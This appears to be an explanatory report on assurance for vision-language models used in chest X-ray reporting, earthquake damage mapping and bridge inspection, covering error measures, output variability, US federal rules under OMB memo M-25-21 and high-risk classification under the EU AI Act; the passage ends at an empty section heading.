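# Assurance requirements for vision-language models in disaster response, medical imaging and infrastructure planning

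## What vision-language models do and what assurance means

A vision-language model (VLM) is an artificial intelligence system that takes an image and a question or instruction and produces text, which can range from one word to a report of several paragraphs. VLMs grew out of the image-captioning systems of the 2010s, which described pictures but accepted no instructions. They became widely available in 2023, when OpenAI let ChatGPT users upload photographs. Hospitals, emergency agencies and owners of bridges and roads are starting to use VLMs on images that a trained person would otherwise read alone. Assurance is the evidence and review that justify relying on such a system for a stated use.

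The amount of evidence needed depends on who acts on the model's text and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Three invented cases illustrate the range.

A patient arrives at a hospital short of breath. A VLM drafts a report on the chest X-ray: "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." A radiologist corrects and signs the draft, and the emergency doctor treats the patient based on the signed report. Pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, and it can kill quickly if it grows. If the draft omits a pneumothorax and the radiologist also misses it, the patient may go home with it. A false alarm leads to another scan or, at worst, an unnecessary chest tube.

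After an earthquake, a drone photographs a street from above, and a vision-language model (VLM) describes one building as a "two-storey house, roof intact, no visible damage." A coordinator uses hundreds of such descriptions to choose where search teams go first. A house can keep its roof while its ground floor collapses, so if the VLM misses the damage, people may be left under the rubble. If it reports damage to a sound building, a team goes there unnecessarily and help is delayed elsewhere.

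An inspector photographs a steel bridge girder, and the VLM outputs "Hairline crack, about 10 cm, beside the weld." The owner's engineer then closes a lane, sends a crew for a closer look, or waits for the next inspection, perhaps two years away. A crack the model misses can grow until that inspection, and a false alarm can close a lane and take up a crew's day.

The same error rate can be tolerable in a hospital but unacceptable after an earthquake, because errors are less likely to be caught after the earthquake. A radiologist looks at the same X-ray as the model and may catch what it missed, although a radiologist who trusts the model's draft may look less carefully. If the model labels a damaged house as intact, probably nobody will look at the photograph again.

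### From image to answer

Google's MedGemma is an openly available family of medical models that can draft chest X-ray reports. It is a convenient example because the *MedGemma Technical Report* (Google Research and Google DeepMind, 2025) describes its design. MedGemma has a vision encoder, a projector and a language model, which the survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats as the standard parts.

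Software first resizes the X-ray to 896 × 896 pixels. The vision encoder cuts it into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. It turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the patch's visual content. Averaging neighbouring vectors then shrinks the grid to 16 × 16, or 256 vectors. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives these figures for Gemma 3, the general-purpose model on which Google built MedGemma. The projector converts each vector to the length the language model uses, producing the image's visual tokens. A token is the unit a language model processes. In text it is a word or part of a word, and MedGemma's vocabulary has 262,000 of them.

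Each visual token therefore covers a square of 56 × 56 pixels in the resized image. For small defects, the resizing may matter more than the token size. When a bridge photograph is reduced from 4,480 pixels wide to 896, a crack three pixels wide becomes narrower than one pixel before the encoder receives the image. Some other VLMs accept larger images and produce more tokens for them, so the input size is worth checking before testing.

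The software next joins the visual tokens to the text tokens of the prompt ("Describe the findings in this chest X-ray") in a single sequence. The language model processes that sequence in one pass and then generates the answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, the software picks one entry and appends it, and the cycle repeats until the answer ends. *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making VLMs faster, writes the probability of a whole answer $Y$ of $L$ tokens as

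$$p(Y \mid F^{v}, F^{t}) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p\left(y_j \mid F^{v}, F^{t}, Y_{1:j-1}\right)$$

where $F^{v}$ is the set of visual tokens, $F^{t}$ the text tokens of the prompt, and $Y_{1:j-1}$ the part of the answer that already exists.

This formula has two consequences for testing. First, each word depends on the words before it, so a draft that opens with "No" tends to continue as a negative answer. Second, the image is only one of three influences on the next word, along with the prompt and the answer so far, so a fluent sentence can reflect how radiologists usually write more than what the image shows. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) replaced chest X-rays with blank grey images, and the larger of two MedGemma models still gave the same answer to 85% of the questions.

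### How a classifier differs

An image classifier has a fixed list of outputs. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a function from an image to $M$ numbers between 0 and 1, one for each of $M$ classes. A classifier for pneumothorax and fracture, for example, outputs two numbers. The tester knows every possible answer in advance, so they can collect images with known answers, run the classifier on them and count how many it gets right.

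A VLM $\mathcal{M}$ takes an image $I$ and a question $Q$ and outputs text. Even for multiple-choice tests, *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) needs an "answer extractor" $g$ to map that text to one of the options, so the scored answer is $g(\mathcal{M}(I,Q))$. The score therefore depends on both the model and the extractor.

The term "vision-language model" can mislead because researchers also use it for contrastive models such as OpenAI's CLIP, which compare an image with a list of candidate captions and select the closest. These models behave like classifiers whose list of labels the user can edit. Koddenbrock and colleagues tested models of this kind. Good results for a contrastive model are weak evidence about how well a model that writes reports will perform.

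The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has said that its methods for evaluating software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative devices (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Three properties of VLMs cause most of the difficulty.

Testers of a VLM have to sample questions as well as the images they would sample for a classifier, because users can type anything. The FDA is concerned that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for testing on a representative sample to be practical. Its earlier *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) warned that this breadth makes the limits of a product's intended use hard to confirm. For example, a doctor may ask about rib fractures when the maker tested the tool only for pneumothorax. A maker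 can reduce the problem by fixing the prompt and removing the text box, but this removes much of the flexibility that made a VLM attractive.

When a model answers in free text, someone has to decide whether the answer is right. Even with yes/no questions, Sadanandan and Behzadan had to exclude between 3.2% and 8.7% of responses because the models hedged, refused or went off topic. Full reports are much harder to score. In an example from the radiology AI company Harrison.ai's *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the short and correct answer "Cervical spondylosis" scores zero on measures that count words shared with the reference report. "Cannot be determined from this image" scores about 0.81 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, which is roughly as high as a fully correct report scores. Harrison.ai was promoting its own scoring method, but *RadEval* (2025) also found problems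 with automatic scores. Across all the reports in that comparison, four common automatic scores had no significant relation to the number of significant errors that radiologists counted, and a fifth tended to be higher for reports with more errors. Two of the four, BERTScore and BLEU, did agree with the radiologists when only reports on the same patient study were compared.

Scoring a report with a single number is part of the problem, because a clinically significant error and a harmless difference can lose the same number of points, as *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) points out. Writing "left" for "right" changes one word, and so does writing "tiny" for "small". Newer methods compare reports finding by finding. *RadMatch* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.79 with radiologists' error counts on one test set, where 1 would mean identical ordering and experts reach about 0.81 with each other.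 On a harder set, the correlation fell to 0.52. Human grading is also an uncertain standard. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists who scored the same reports reached a concordance of only 0.44 out of 1, and they flagged critical errors in reports by human colleagues as well as in the model's.

A VLM may change its answer when a question is reworded. For example, it may answer "no" to "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "yes" to "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?", although the two questions mean the same thing. Sadanandan and Behzadan found such reversals at rates from 3% to 37% across nine models, and *PARC* (2025) found that every general VLM it covered was sensitive to the prompt.

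Answers also vary when the input stays the same. Most systems pick each token at random in proportion to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Output often varies even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$. If two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software with a mode that removes this effect. A buyer can ask whether the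 supplier has turned such a mode on.

A model's answers about the same image can vary widely between runs. In *Diagnostic performance of multimodal large language models in detecting pulp stones*, de Araujo, Cavassin and colleagues (2026) sent 64 dental X-ray images six times each to the free versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked whether any tooth contained a pulp stone, a small calcification. GPT-5 gave the same answer all six times for 62.5% of the images, and Gemini did so for 37.5%. Consistency can also depend heavily on how the prompt is arranged. In *Prompt Configurations for Multimodal Large Language Models in Diagnosing and Staging Osteonecrosis*, the average agreement between two runs on hip images was 0.51 under one prompt arrangement and 0.97 under another, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

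A test with one run per image cannot detect whether a model's output varies between runs on the same input. Google tested MedGemma with one run per image unless it stated otherwise. The FDA's 2024 glossary defines a "locked model" as one that gives the same output each time for the same input and does not change with use. A VLM whose output varies between runs does not meet this definition, even if its parameters have not changed since its release.

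### The basic measures

Suppose a hospital runs the drafting tool on 1,000 chest X-rays, and a panel of radiologists has established that 100 of them show a pneumothorax. The panel's answers are the reference standard. The counts below are invented.

| | Pneumothorax present | Pneumothorax absent |
|---|---|---|
| Draft reports it | 90 | 45 |
| Draft does not report it | 10 | 855 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

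Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system finds, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly does not flag, here 855 of 900, or 95%. The system therefore misses ten cases and raises 45 false alarms, and these errors affect patients and staff. If the output is free text, somebody must also decide beforehand whether "possible small pneumothorax" counts as reporting a pneumothorax.

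A buyer who compares models only on overall accuracy can miss large differences in sensitivity and specificity. In the dental study by de Araujo and colleagues, GPT-5 and Gemini were almost equally accurate, at 56.5% and 57.0%. GPT-5 had a sensitivity of 19.2% and a specificity of 96.2%, so it missed most of the stones. Gemini had a sensitivity of 81.8% and a specificity of 30.6%, so it raised false alarms on most of the healthy images.

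How far to trust an alarm depends on how common pneumothorax is among the patients, as well as on the two rates. In the table, 90 of 135 alarms are true, or two in three. If the same tool is used in a clinic where only 1 patient in 100 has a pneumothorax, and both rates stay the same, 1,000 X-rays will produce 9 true alarms and about 50 false ones.

Test results may not hold in use because of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it later receives. Koddenbrock and colleagues treat each domain, a set of conditions for acquiring images, as having its own distribution of images and answers. A test set estimates the error rate only for the domain it came from. A model's error rate on clear daytime photographs of hurricane damage in Florida is therefore weak evidence of its error rate on images of a smoky city after an earthquake.

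Robustness is how well performance holds when inputs differ from the clean test data, by accident or by design. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), using the wording of an international standard, defines it as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances." Saxena and colleagues measure it by subtracting accuracy on degraded images from accuracy on clean ones. One kind of mild blur lowered the models' accuracy by about 8 percentage points on one benchmark. Koddenbrock and colleagues count how often degrading an image changes the model's answer. This method is easy to apply and useful when no reference answers exist, as in the first hours of a disaster, but a model that gives the same wrong answers before and after degradation gets a perfect score.

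Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a VLM attaches "80% confident" to 200 crack descriptions, about 160 should be correct. Confidence is hard to extract from a VLM because token probabilities measure how likely a wording is. For example, "enlarged heart" and "cardiomegaly" mean the same thing, but the model splits probability between them.

None of these numbers amounts to assurance until someone relates it to a specific use. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* describes assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating. For the bridge, an engineer might measure sensitivity to cracks above a stated width, evaluate whether 92% is high enough when the next inspection is two years away, and communicate the answer and its limits to the people who will rely on it. Assurance has to cover the product as people will use it, including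 the prompt, the image resizing and the screen. Companies often build such products on another company's foundation model, a large model that can be adapted for many products. The FDA's 2026 discussion paper therefore raises the possibility of evaluating the final device and "not the foundation model standing alone."

### Four kinds of requirement

Documents about AI testing tend to use "should", "must" and "require" whatever their legal force. A practical way to sort these documents is by what happens to someone who ignores them.

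Binding law applies to everyone within its scope, and a regulator or court can enforce it. Examples include the European Union's AI Act and the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The US act's definition of a device covers products intended for diagnosing disease, with some software exclusions, and a product that meets the definition comes under FDA oversight whether or not its maker agrees with the classification.

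Some AI policies bind only government agencies. Memorandum M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget sets requirements that US federal agencies must meet before they use high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. The memorandum places no duty on a private hospital that buys the same model as a federal agency.

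Proposals open for comment are not binding. The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is an early-stage example. The agency states that the paper "does not represent draft or final guidance", and it accepted comments until October 19, 2026. Manufacturers can read the paper to see the direction of the FDA's thinking, but it sets no requirements for them to meet.

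Voluntary standards and guidance are finished documents that an organisation may choose to follow. One example is the UK text on assurance, which the OECD's catalogue entry *Introduction to AI Assurance* (2026) lists as a guidance initiative. A contract can make a voluntary standard binding on a supplier, for example when a city writes the standard into its agreement with a drone-mapping company.

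All four can be relevant to a single product. If a US veterans' hospital uses a tool that drafts chest X-ray reports for diagnosis, device law governs the product and federal AI policy governs the hospital's use of it. The discussion paper adds no duty for either, and following NIST's advice on realistic test sets is optional.

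## Classifying and approving a use in a US federal agency

A federal agency that wants to use a VLM has to follow M-25-21, a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Its title is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memo covers AI that an agency builds or buys and AI that a contractor runs for it, but not national security systems or most research. It creates no rights for the public, so compliance depends on OMB, inspectors general and the agencies themselves.

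OMB does not appear to have amended the memo since issuing it on April 3, 2025. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) was still advising agencies on how to apply it, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

### Deciding whether a use is high-impact

An official first decides whether the planned use is high-impact, because the minimum safeguards apply only if it is. A use is high-impact if the output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on an interest OMB lists. These interests include human health and safety, critical infrastructure, public safety, and access to critical government resources or services. Officials classify each use rather than each model, so the same VLM can be high-impact in one office but not in another.

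OMB presumes that a use is high-impact if the output is a principal basis for an agency's decision or action in certain fields. These are the relevant ones here:

- safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, government facilities and emergency services;
- the design, construction or testing of public infrastructure whose failure would pose a significant safety risk;
- in healthcare, the medically relevant functions of medical devices, and patient diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment;
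- decisions on requests for critical federal services and benefits, and the detection of fraud in them.

The wording leaves bridge inspection slightly unclear. A VLM that checks welds on a bridge under construction plainly belongs to construction and testing, but one that looks for cracks in a bridge carrying traffic fits better under critical infrastructure. If an engineer uses the crack-detection VLM's output to decide whether to close a lane, the VLM meets the general definition whichever category applies.

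Most disputes are about the meaning of "principal basis", which OMB does not define. A use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so a radiologist's signature on the report does not settle the classification. But OMB accepts that AI can be part of a diagnosis or a benefits decision without being high-impact, if its output is not a principal basis for the result.

For hiring, OPM has proposed that an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the AI-assisted work, because the official's own review then justifies the decision. This test is also helpful outside hiring because it depends on what the official actually examined. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool can strongly influence the outcome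 by summarising and recommending job candidates without being subject to the safeguards.

OMB's text gives some support to a broader reading than agencies tend to use. The phrase "a principal basis" allows a decision to have several, so an AI output can be one even if the official also considered something else. OMB also recognises that AI can create risk when it "merely informs" a decision, although it imposes no duties on that ground. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, would prefer to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. She told FedScoop, for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that this is much easier to determine.

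### Three uses

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has an AI tool that maps damage from aerial and satellite imagery. It first deployed the tool in 2022, according to the OECD's *Geospatial Damage Assessments (GDA) model*. FEMA wants to understand the full extent of a disaster within 72 hours, and its *Geospatial Damage Assessment Outputs* gives the purpose as "initial situational awareness and expedited recovery planning." Drones can supply similar imagery, as they did after Hurricanes Debby and Helene (*Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, 2025).

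Suppose a VLM labels the buildings on such a map. If coordinators use the map to see which districts are worst hit, but send out teams based on emergency calls and reports from the ground, it is probably not a principal basis for any decision. Because the use is so close to emergency services, it is prudent to record that conclusion and list the other sources. If an earthquake has cut the phones, however, the map may be all that a coordinator has, and the choice of where to search first will depend on it. An official who classifies the map should plan for that situation, because that is when people will rely on the map most.

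The use is more clearly high-impact when an agency uses the same map to decide who gets aid. FEMA already uses assessments made from imagery to speed up emergency assistance to storm survivors, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *How Geospatial Imaging and IT Inform FEMA’s Disaster Response*. If the label "destroyed" releases money to a household, or "no visible damage" holds it back, the output is a principal basis for a decision about benefits. That is still true if a caseworker approves each payment from the label alone. It might not be true if an inspector visits every house first, although the map could still determine who waits longest.

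An agency that first uses a model for situational awareness and later uses it for aid decisions has to classify the use again. OMB's definition of a "significant modification" includes a significant change of purpose that makes earlier evaluations misleading. An earlier evaluation could mislead here because a map can be accurate enough to rank districts and still be wrong about many individual houses.

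A VLM that reads scans in a veterans' hospital falls under the presumption that AI used for patient diagnosis is high-impact. The hospital could use OPM's reasoning to argue that a radiologist who reads the whole scan before opening the draft reaches an independent decision. That argument is weak if the software shows the draft first, because the radiologist then starts from the model's findings. It is also hard to reconcile with the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) classifying Ambient AI Scribe, which turns conversations between clinicians and patients into notes, as high-impact. A tool that drafts diagnoses can hardly rank lower. The hospital should treat the VLM as high-impact and check separately whether FDA device rules apply.

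### Testing before deployment

An agency must carry out seven minimum practices for a high-impact use: pre-deployment testing, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, operator training, human oversight, a way to appeal, and consultation with users and the public.

OMB requires the agency to develop tests and risk mitigation plans that "reflect expected real-world outcomes" and to identify the benefits it expects. It leaves the number of images, the measures and the reference standard to the agency. For the veterans' hospital, the natural outcome to test is how often findings are missing from signed reports on its own patients, which a vendor's benchmark score does not measure.

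Many agencies will buy a VLM as an online service and never see its code, parameters or training data, but they still have to test it. OMB lets them either query the service and observe the outputs, or give evaluation data to the vendor and get the results back. Querying is usually better for a VLM because the agency keeps the reference answers, uses the prompts its staff will use, and can send the same image several times to see whether the answer changes. If the vendor runs the test, the agency has to trust the vendor to report every failure.

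Test images may leave the agency, and if a vendor trains on them, the next test will be too easy. In its procurement advice, OMB recommends checking that vendors do not train on the test data and using contract terms that bar them from using agency data to improve their commercial products without permission.

A later OMB memo on buying language models, M-26-04, adds to these rules without changing them. It expires after two years unless OMB extends it. Agencies must obtain vendor documents that describe how the model was trained and how it scored on accuracy and bias benchmarks, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. These scores can help an agency decide what to test, but they come from the vendor's images and prompts.

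### The impact assessment and the signature

The agency must complete an impact assessment before it deploys the system and update it periodically afterwards. The assessment has seven required parts:

- the intended purpose and expected benefit compared with the existing process, supported by metrics or qualitative analysis, such as reporting times with and without drafts;
- the quality of the data and the model's suitability, with a summary of the data behind its design, training, testing and operation;
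- the potential impacts of using or not using the AI, including those on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, with planned mitigations;
- a schedule for reassessment, and procedures for reassessing after a significant modification;
- direct costs and any expected savings;
- the results of an independent review;
- the signature of the person who accepts the risk.

Two of these parts need particular care with a VLM. If the product is built on another company's foundation model, the agency may be unable to summarise the training data. It should then enter "unknown" and explain how testing makes up for the missing information. The part on impacts names privacy, civil rights and civil liberties but not physical safety. An official who follows the wording closely could overlook harms such as missed fractures, so a hospital or disaster agency has to add physical harm itself.

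The independent reviewer works for the same agency but must have had no part in developing the system. The reviewer checks the assessment for concerns and gaps, and the agency must include any comments in the file and show them to the person accepting the risk. OMB does not require the reviewer to repeat the tests or have expertise in the subject, such as radiology or earthquakes, and the reviewer cannot veto the deployment. An agency that wants a serious review has to choose someone who can recognize a bad test set and give them the test results along with the assessment.

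The person who signs accepts the remaining risk on the agency's behalf. OMB wants this to happen at "the lowest appropriate level" and encourages agencies to choose an official who is accountable for the mission's outcome. In a hospital that might be the head of radiology, who would also be accountable for a missed pneumothorax. The computer system still needs a separate security authorisation from the agency. OMB does not give the signer a method for weighing the results.

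The other five practices have more qualifications. The agency must monitor for unforeseen circumstances and for changes in the system, its data or its context. Operators need periodic training on the particular system and how their agency uses it. The agency must provide suitable human oversight and, "when practicable", a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. People affected by a decision must have a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". For example, a household seeking disaster aid can contest a label of "no visible damage". Users and the public must be able to send feedback where appropriate.

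### No threshold for accuracy or robustness

M-25-21 sets no minimum accuracy, sensitivity or robustness, so a VLM that finds 60% of pneumothoraces and one that finds 95% can both satisfy its testing requirement. OMB lists outputs that are "not robust" among the sources of risk and tells agencies to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that does not perform "at an appropriate level", but does not define that level.

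The public record has the same limitation. Each agency must publish an annual inventory of its AI uses, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets out nine questions on risk management for deployed high-impact uses. The questions cover whether the agency has conducted pre-deployment testing, but not what the testing found. Agencies answer the question on potential impacts in free text and the other eight by choosing from a list.

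Some agencies publish figures anyway. VA reports 98.12% accuracy for a tool that fills in memoranda on toxic exposure, according to Military Times, but other entries in its inventory give only a basic description. Officials at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, told the newspaper that organisations should set thresholds for correcting or retiring a system. An agency that follows this advice has to choose its own thresholds and should do so before it sees the test results.

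### Determinations, waivers, pilots and shutdown

An agency can avoid some or all of the seven practices in three ways. The first is to determine that a use in a category presumed to be high-impact does not meet the definition. The responsible official must put this determination in writing and notify the agency's chief AI officer, who can overturn it at any time. The agency must also publish a summary with its justification, as far as law and policy allow.

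A waiver is for a use that does meet the definition. The chief AI officer may waive one or more practices for a specific system after finding, from a risk assessment of that system in its context, that compliance would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A disaster agency might argue that waiting for an independent review would delay a search for survivors. The officer cannot delegate the decision and must certify each year that the waiver is still valid. The agency reports each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publishes a summary. Agencies with no determinations or waivers must say so publicly, as the VA inspector general's office did in *Artificial Intelligence Reporting*.

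Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration, but the agency must still apply those practices "where practicable". The chief AI officer must certify and track each pilot. People who interact with the AI must be able to opt in and out where possible, though opting out makes little sense for someone whose house is in a drone photograph. OMB sets no maximum number of patients, buildings or months, so a hospital that wants to try a VLM should write its own end date into the certification.

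If a high-impact use meets neither the minimum practices nor the terms of any of these routes, the agency must safely discontinue it. OMB gave agencies 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document compliance. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) promised in its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) to stop using any tool that missed the deadline until the tool complied. HHS had not yet written its waiver procedure.

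### How agencies have applied the rules

Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025 and classified 445 of them, or 12%, as high-impact, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop found in OMB's consolidated list that another 110 uses fell into categories presumed to be high-impact, but agencies determined that they were not. Several agencies changed their inventories around the April deadline, some adding detail about safeguards and some removing the high-impact label.

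The difference in how the two health departments classify their uses is hard to explain by their work alone. VA classed 215 of its 367 uses as high-impact, including tools that help clinicians analyse images. HHS classed two of nearly 450 as high-impact, both still in development, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*. HHS determined that 13 other uses in categories presumed to be high-impact did not qualify. One extracts information about separated families from scanned notices, and HHS reasoned that it was "narrowly focused on extracting key data points". An agency could accurately describe a VLM that labels damaged houses in the same way, but the description would not show whether anyone uses the labels to decide who gets aid.

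Of VA's 367 uses, 138 were deployed, 21 were pilots, 136 were in development and 72 had been retired, according to MeriTalk. VA told Military Times that it discontinues any use it cannot bring into compliance. But it did not class its two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, as high-impact, although staff may use them for work involving patient information. In *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), VA's inspector general had already warned of a potential patient safety risk. The full review that followed, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, reports that VA leaders compared the tools to search engines and put the responsibility on users. The inspectors also found no AI-specific way to report safety events linked to AI-written documentation.

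For VLMs, this gap may matter more than any single classification. If a clinician can give a scan to a general chat tool, the hospital has a tool that can be used for diagnosis but that nobody has tested for that purpose. VA agreed to consider applying the safeguards for high-impact tools to chat tools in clinical use, and agreed in principle to define which clinical uses it permits.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes FEMA, listed 51 active uses as high-impact in January 2026 and 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. For most of the 46 it reasoned that the AI only supported a decision, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). DHS did not update its inventory for the April deadline until July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes what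 changed:

- Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers, gave no justification and deleted its earlier answers on risk management.
- DHS downgraded a visa database that uses facial recognition, but explained that it works as an advanced search function and is not a principal basis for any decision.
- Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence plate reader back to pilot status, although DHS had reported it as operational since September 2025.
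- The Transportation Security Administration's "Answer Engine", a screening tool, moved up to high-impact.

A downgrade can be correct, and the visa entry at least states a reason that outsiders can examine. The traveller entry states none, which seems to fall short of OMB's rule on public justifications unless DHS published one elsewhere or had legal grounds to withhold it. Returning an operational tool to pilot status is also doubtful, because a pilot must be limited in scale and duration, however it is labelled in the inventory.

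In July, the Coast Guard retired one image-reading tool for emergencies, a high-impact system for detecting people in distress in the water. The earlier inventory had listed it as a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2024. FedScoop's account of the July changes names no FEMA tool. Anyone who relies on a FEMA damage map can check its entry in the DHS inventory to see whether it is listed as high-impact and for what purpose, since an entry for situational awareness would not cover decisions on aid.

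Inspectors general can challenge a classification. Managers at the Small Business Administration said that a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans was not high-impact, and the agency had left it out of its inventory. The inspector general disagreed, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency accepted a recommendation to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

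A revised DHS directive that took effect in September 2026 allows the department's chief AI officer to waive any of the directive's requirements, including its prohibitions, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology criticised the lack of independent review, public notice and an expiry date. The directive still requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, which includes M-25-21. To skip testing a high-impact damage map, the chief AI officer must therefore make the written finding that OMB requires, report it within 30 days and certify it every year.

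## Classifying and approving a system under European Union law

Unlike M-25-21, the EU AI Act applies to private hospitals and software companies as well as public agencies. It divides most duties between the provider and the deployer of an AI system. The provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. For a tool that drafts X-ray reports, the provider is usually the company that sells it and the deployer is the hospital.

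The Act's main duties on testing, documentation and oversight concern high-risk AI systems and do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists both the 2024 Act and this amendment as in force. Classification already matters to companies because a product they design today will probably still be on sale when the duties start.

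### Two routes to high-risk status

Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, which include those on medical devices, lifts and toys. That product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, a check against the legal requirements that usually involves an independent organisation called a notified body. Article 6(2) covers only the specific uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas.

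Both routes depend on the intended purpose, which the provider states in its instructions, technical documents and sales material. Under M-25-21, by contrast, classification depends on how much an agency relies on the output in making a decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that a human check does not change whether a purpose is on the Annex III list. The draft, published for consultation in May 2026, is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

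A provider can exempt an Annex III system under Article 6(3) if the system is intended to do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
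- perform a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or searching files.

Systems that profile people cannot use the exemption. The provider makes the assessment itself, but must document it before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council shortened the registration form but kept the requirement to register.

### A tool that drafts X-ray reports

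The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Its Rule 11 puts software that informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. The class rises to IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A missed pneumothorax can be fatal, so a manufacturer that claims class IIa for a chest X-ray tool should expect questions about that classification. Classes IIa, IIb and III all require assessment by a notified body, so the tool meets both conditions of Article 6(1) of the AI Act and is high-risk.

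The manufacturer cannot avoid this by calling the draft a preparatory task, because the exemption for such tasks covers only Annex III systems, as the European Commission points out. Software that only turns a radiologist's dictation into text is probably not a medical device. If the drafting tool also moves urgent patients up the queue in an emergency department, it may fall under Annex III's entry on triage. The manufacturer would then follow the device procedure for both classifications.

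### A damage map that sets the order of rescue

Point 5(d) of Annex III covers systems for evaluating emergency calls and for triage. It also covers systems used "to establish priority in the dispatching of" emergency first response services (SpringLex, 2024, an unofficial copy of the Act). According to the Commission's draft, these services may include search and rescue organisations. A map that tells teams which buildings to search first therefore fits the entry.

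A map that shows damage but leaves a coordinator to decide the order of response is harder to classify. The European Commission gives several similar examples. A wildfire system that recommends where to send staff is high-risk, even though people make the decision. A flood-forecasting system with no link to dispatch is not on the list of high-risk uses. A system that combines readings from drones, sensors and responders to show a commander where casualties are is on the list but exempt, because it presents existing facts without evaluating them.

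The casualty example does not help a map provider, because a VLM's label of "no visible damage" is a judgement about a particular house, not a sensor reading. Under the draft, a system that scores, ranks or evaluates cases does more than a preparatory or narrow procedural task. Splitting the product in two does not help either, because the Commission would treat a VLM that describes the houses and another program that ranks the descriptions as one system.

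A map with severity labels that coordinators use to decide where to search first is high-risk, while software that only files drone photographs by street and time is probably exempt.

Another of the Commission's examples fits this reading less well. A tool that interprets weather data to help place firefighters before a probable emergency is exempt, partly because analysts and a commander confirm the priorities. Yet the same draft says that a provider cannot lower a system's classification simply by requiring human involvement. Relying on the firefighting example to exempt a map used after an earthquake would also be risky, since the example concerns preparation before an emergency.

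### A planning survey of street images

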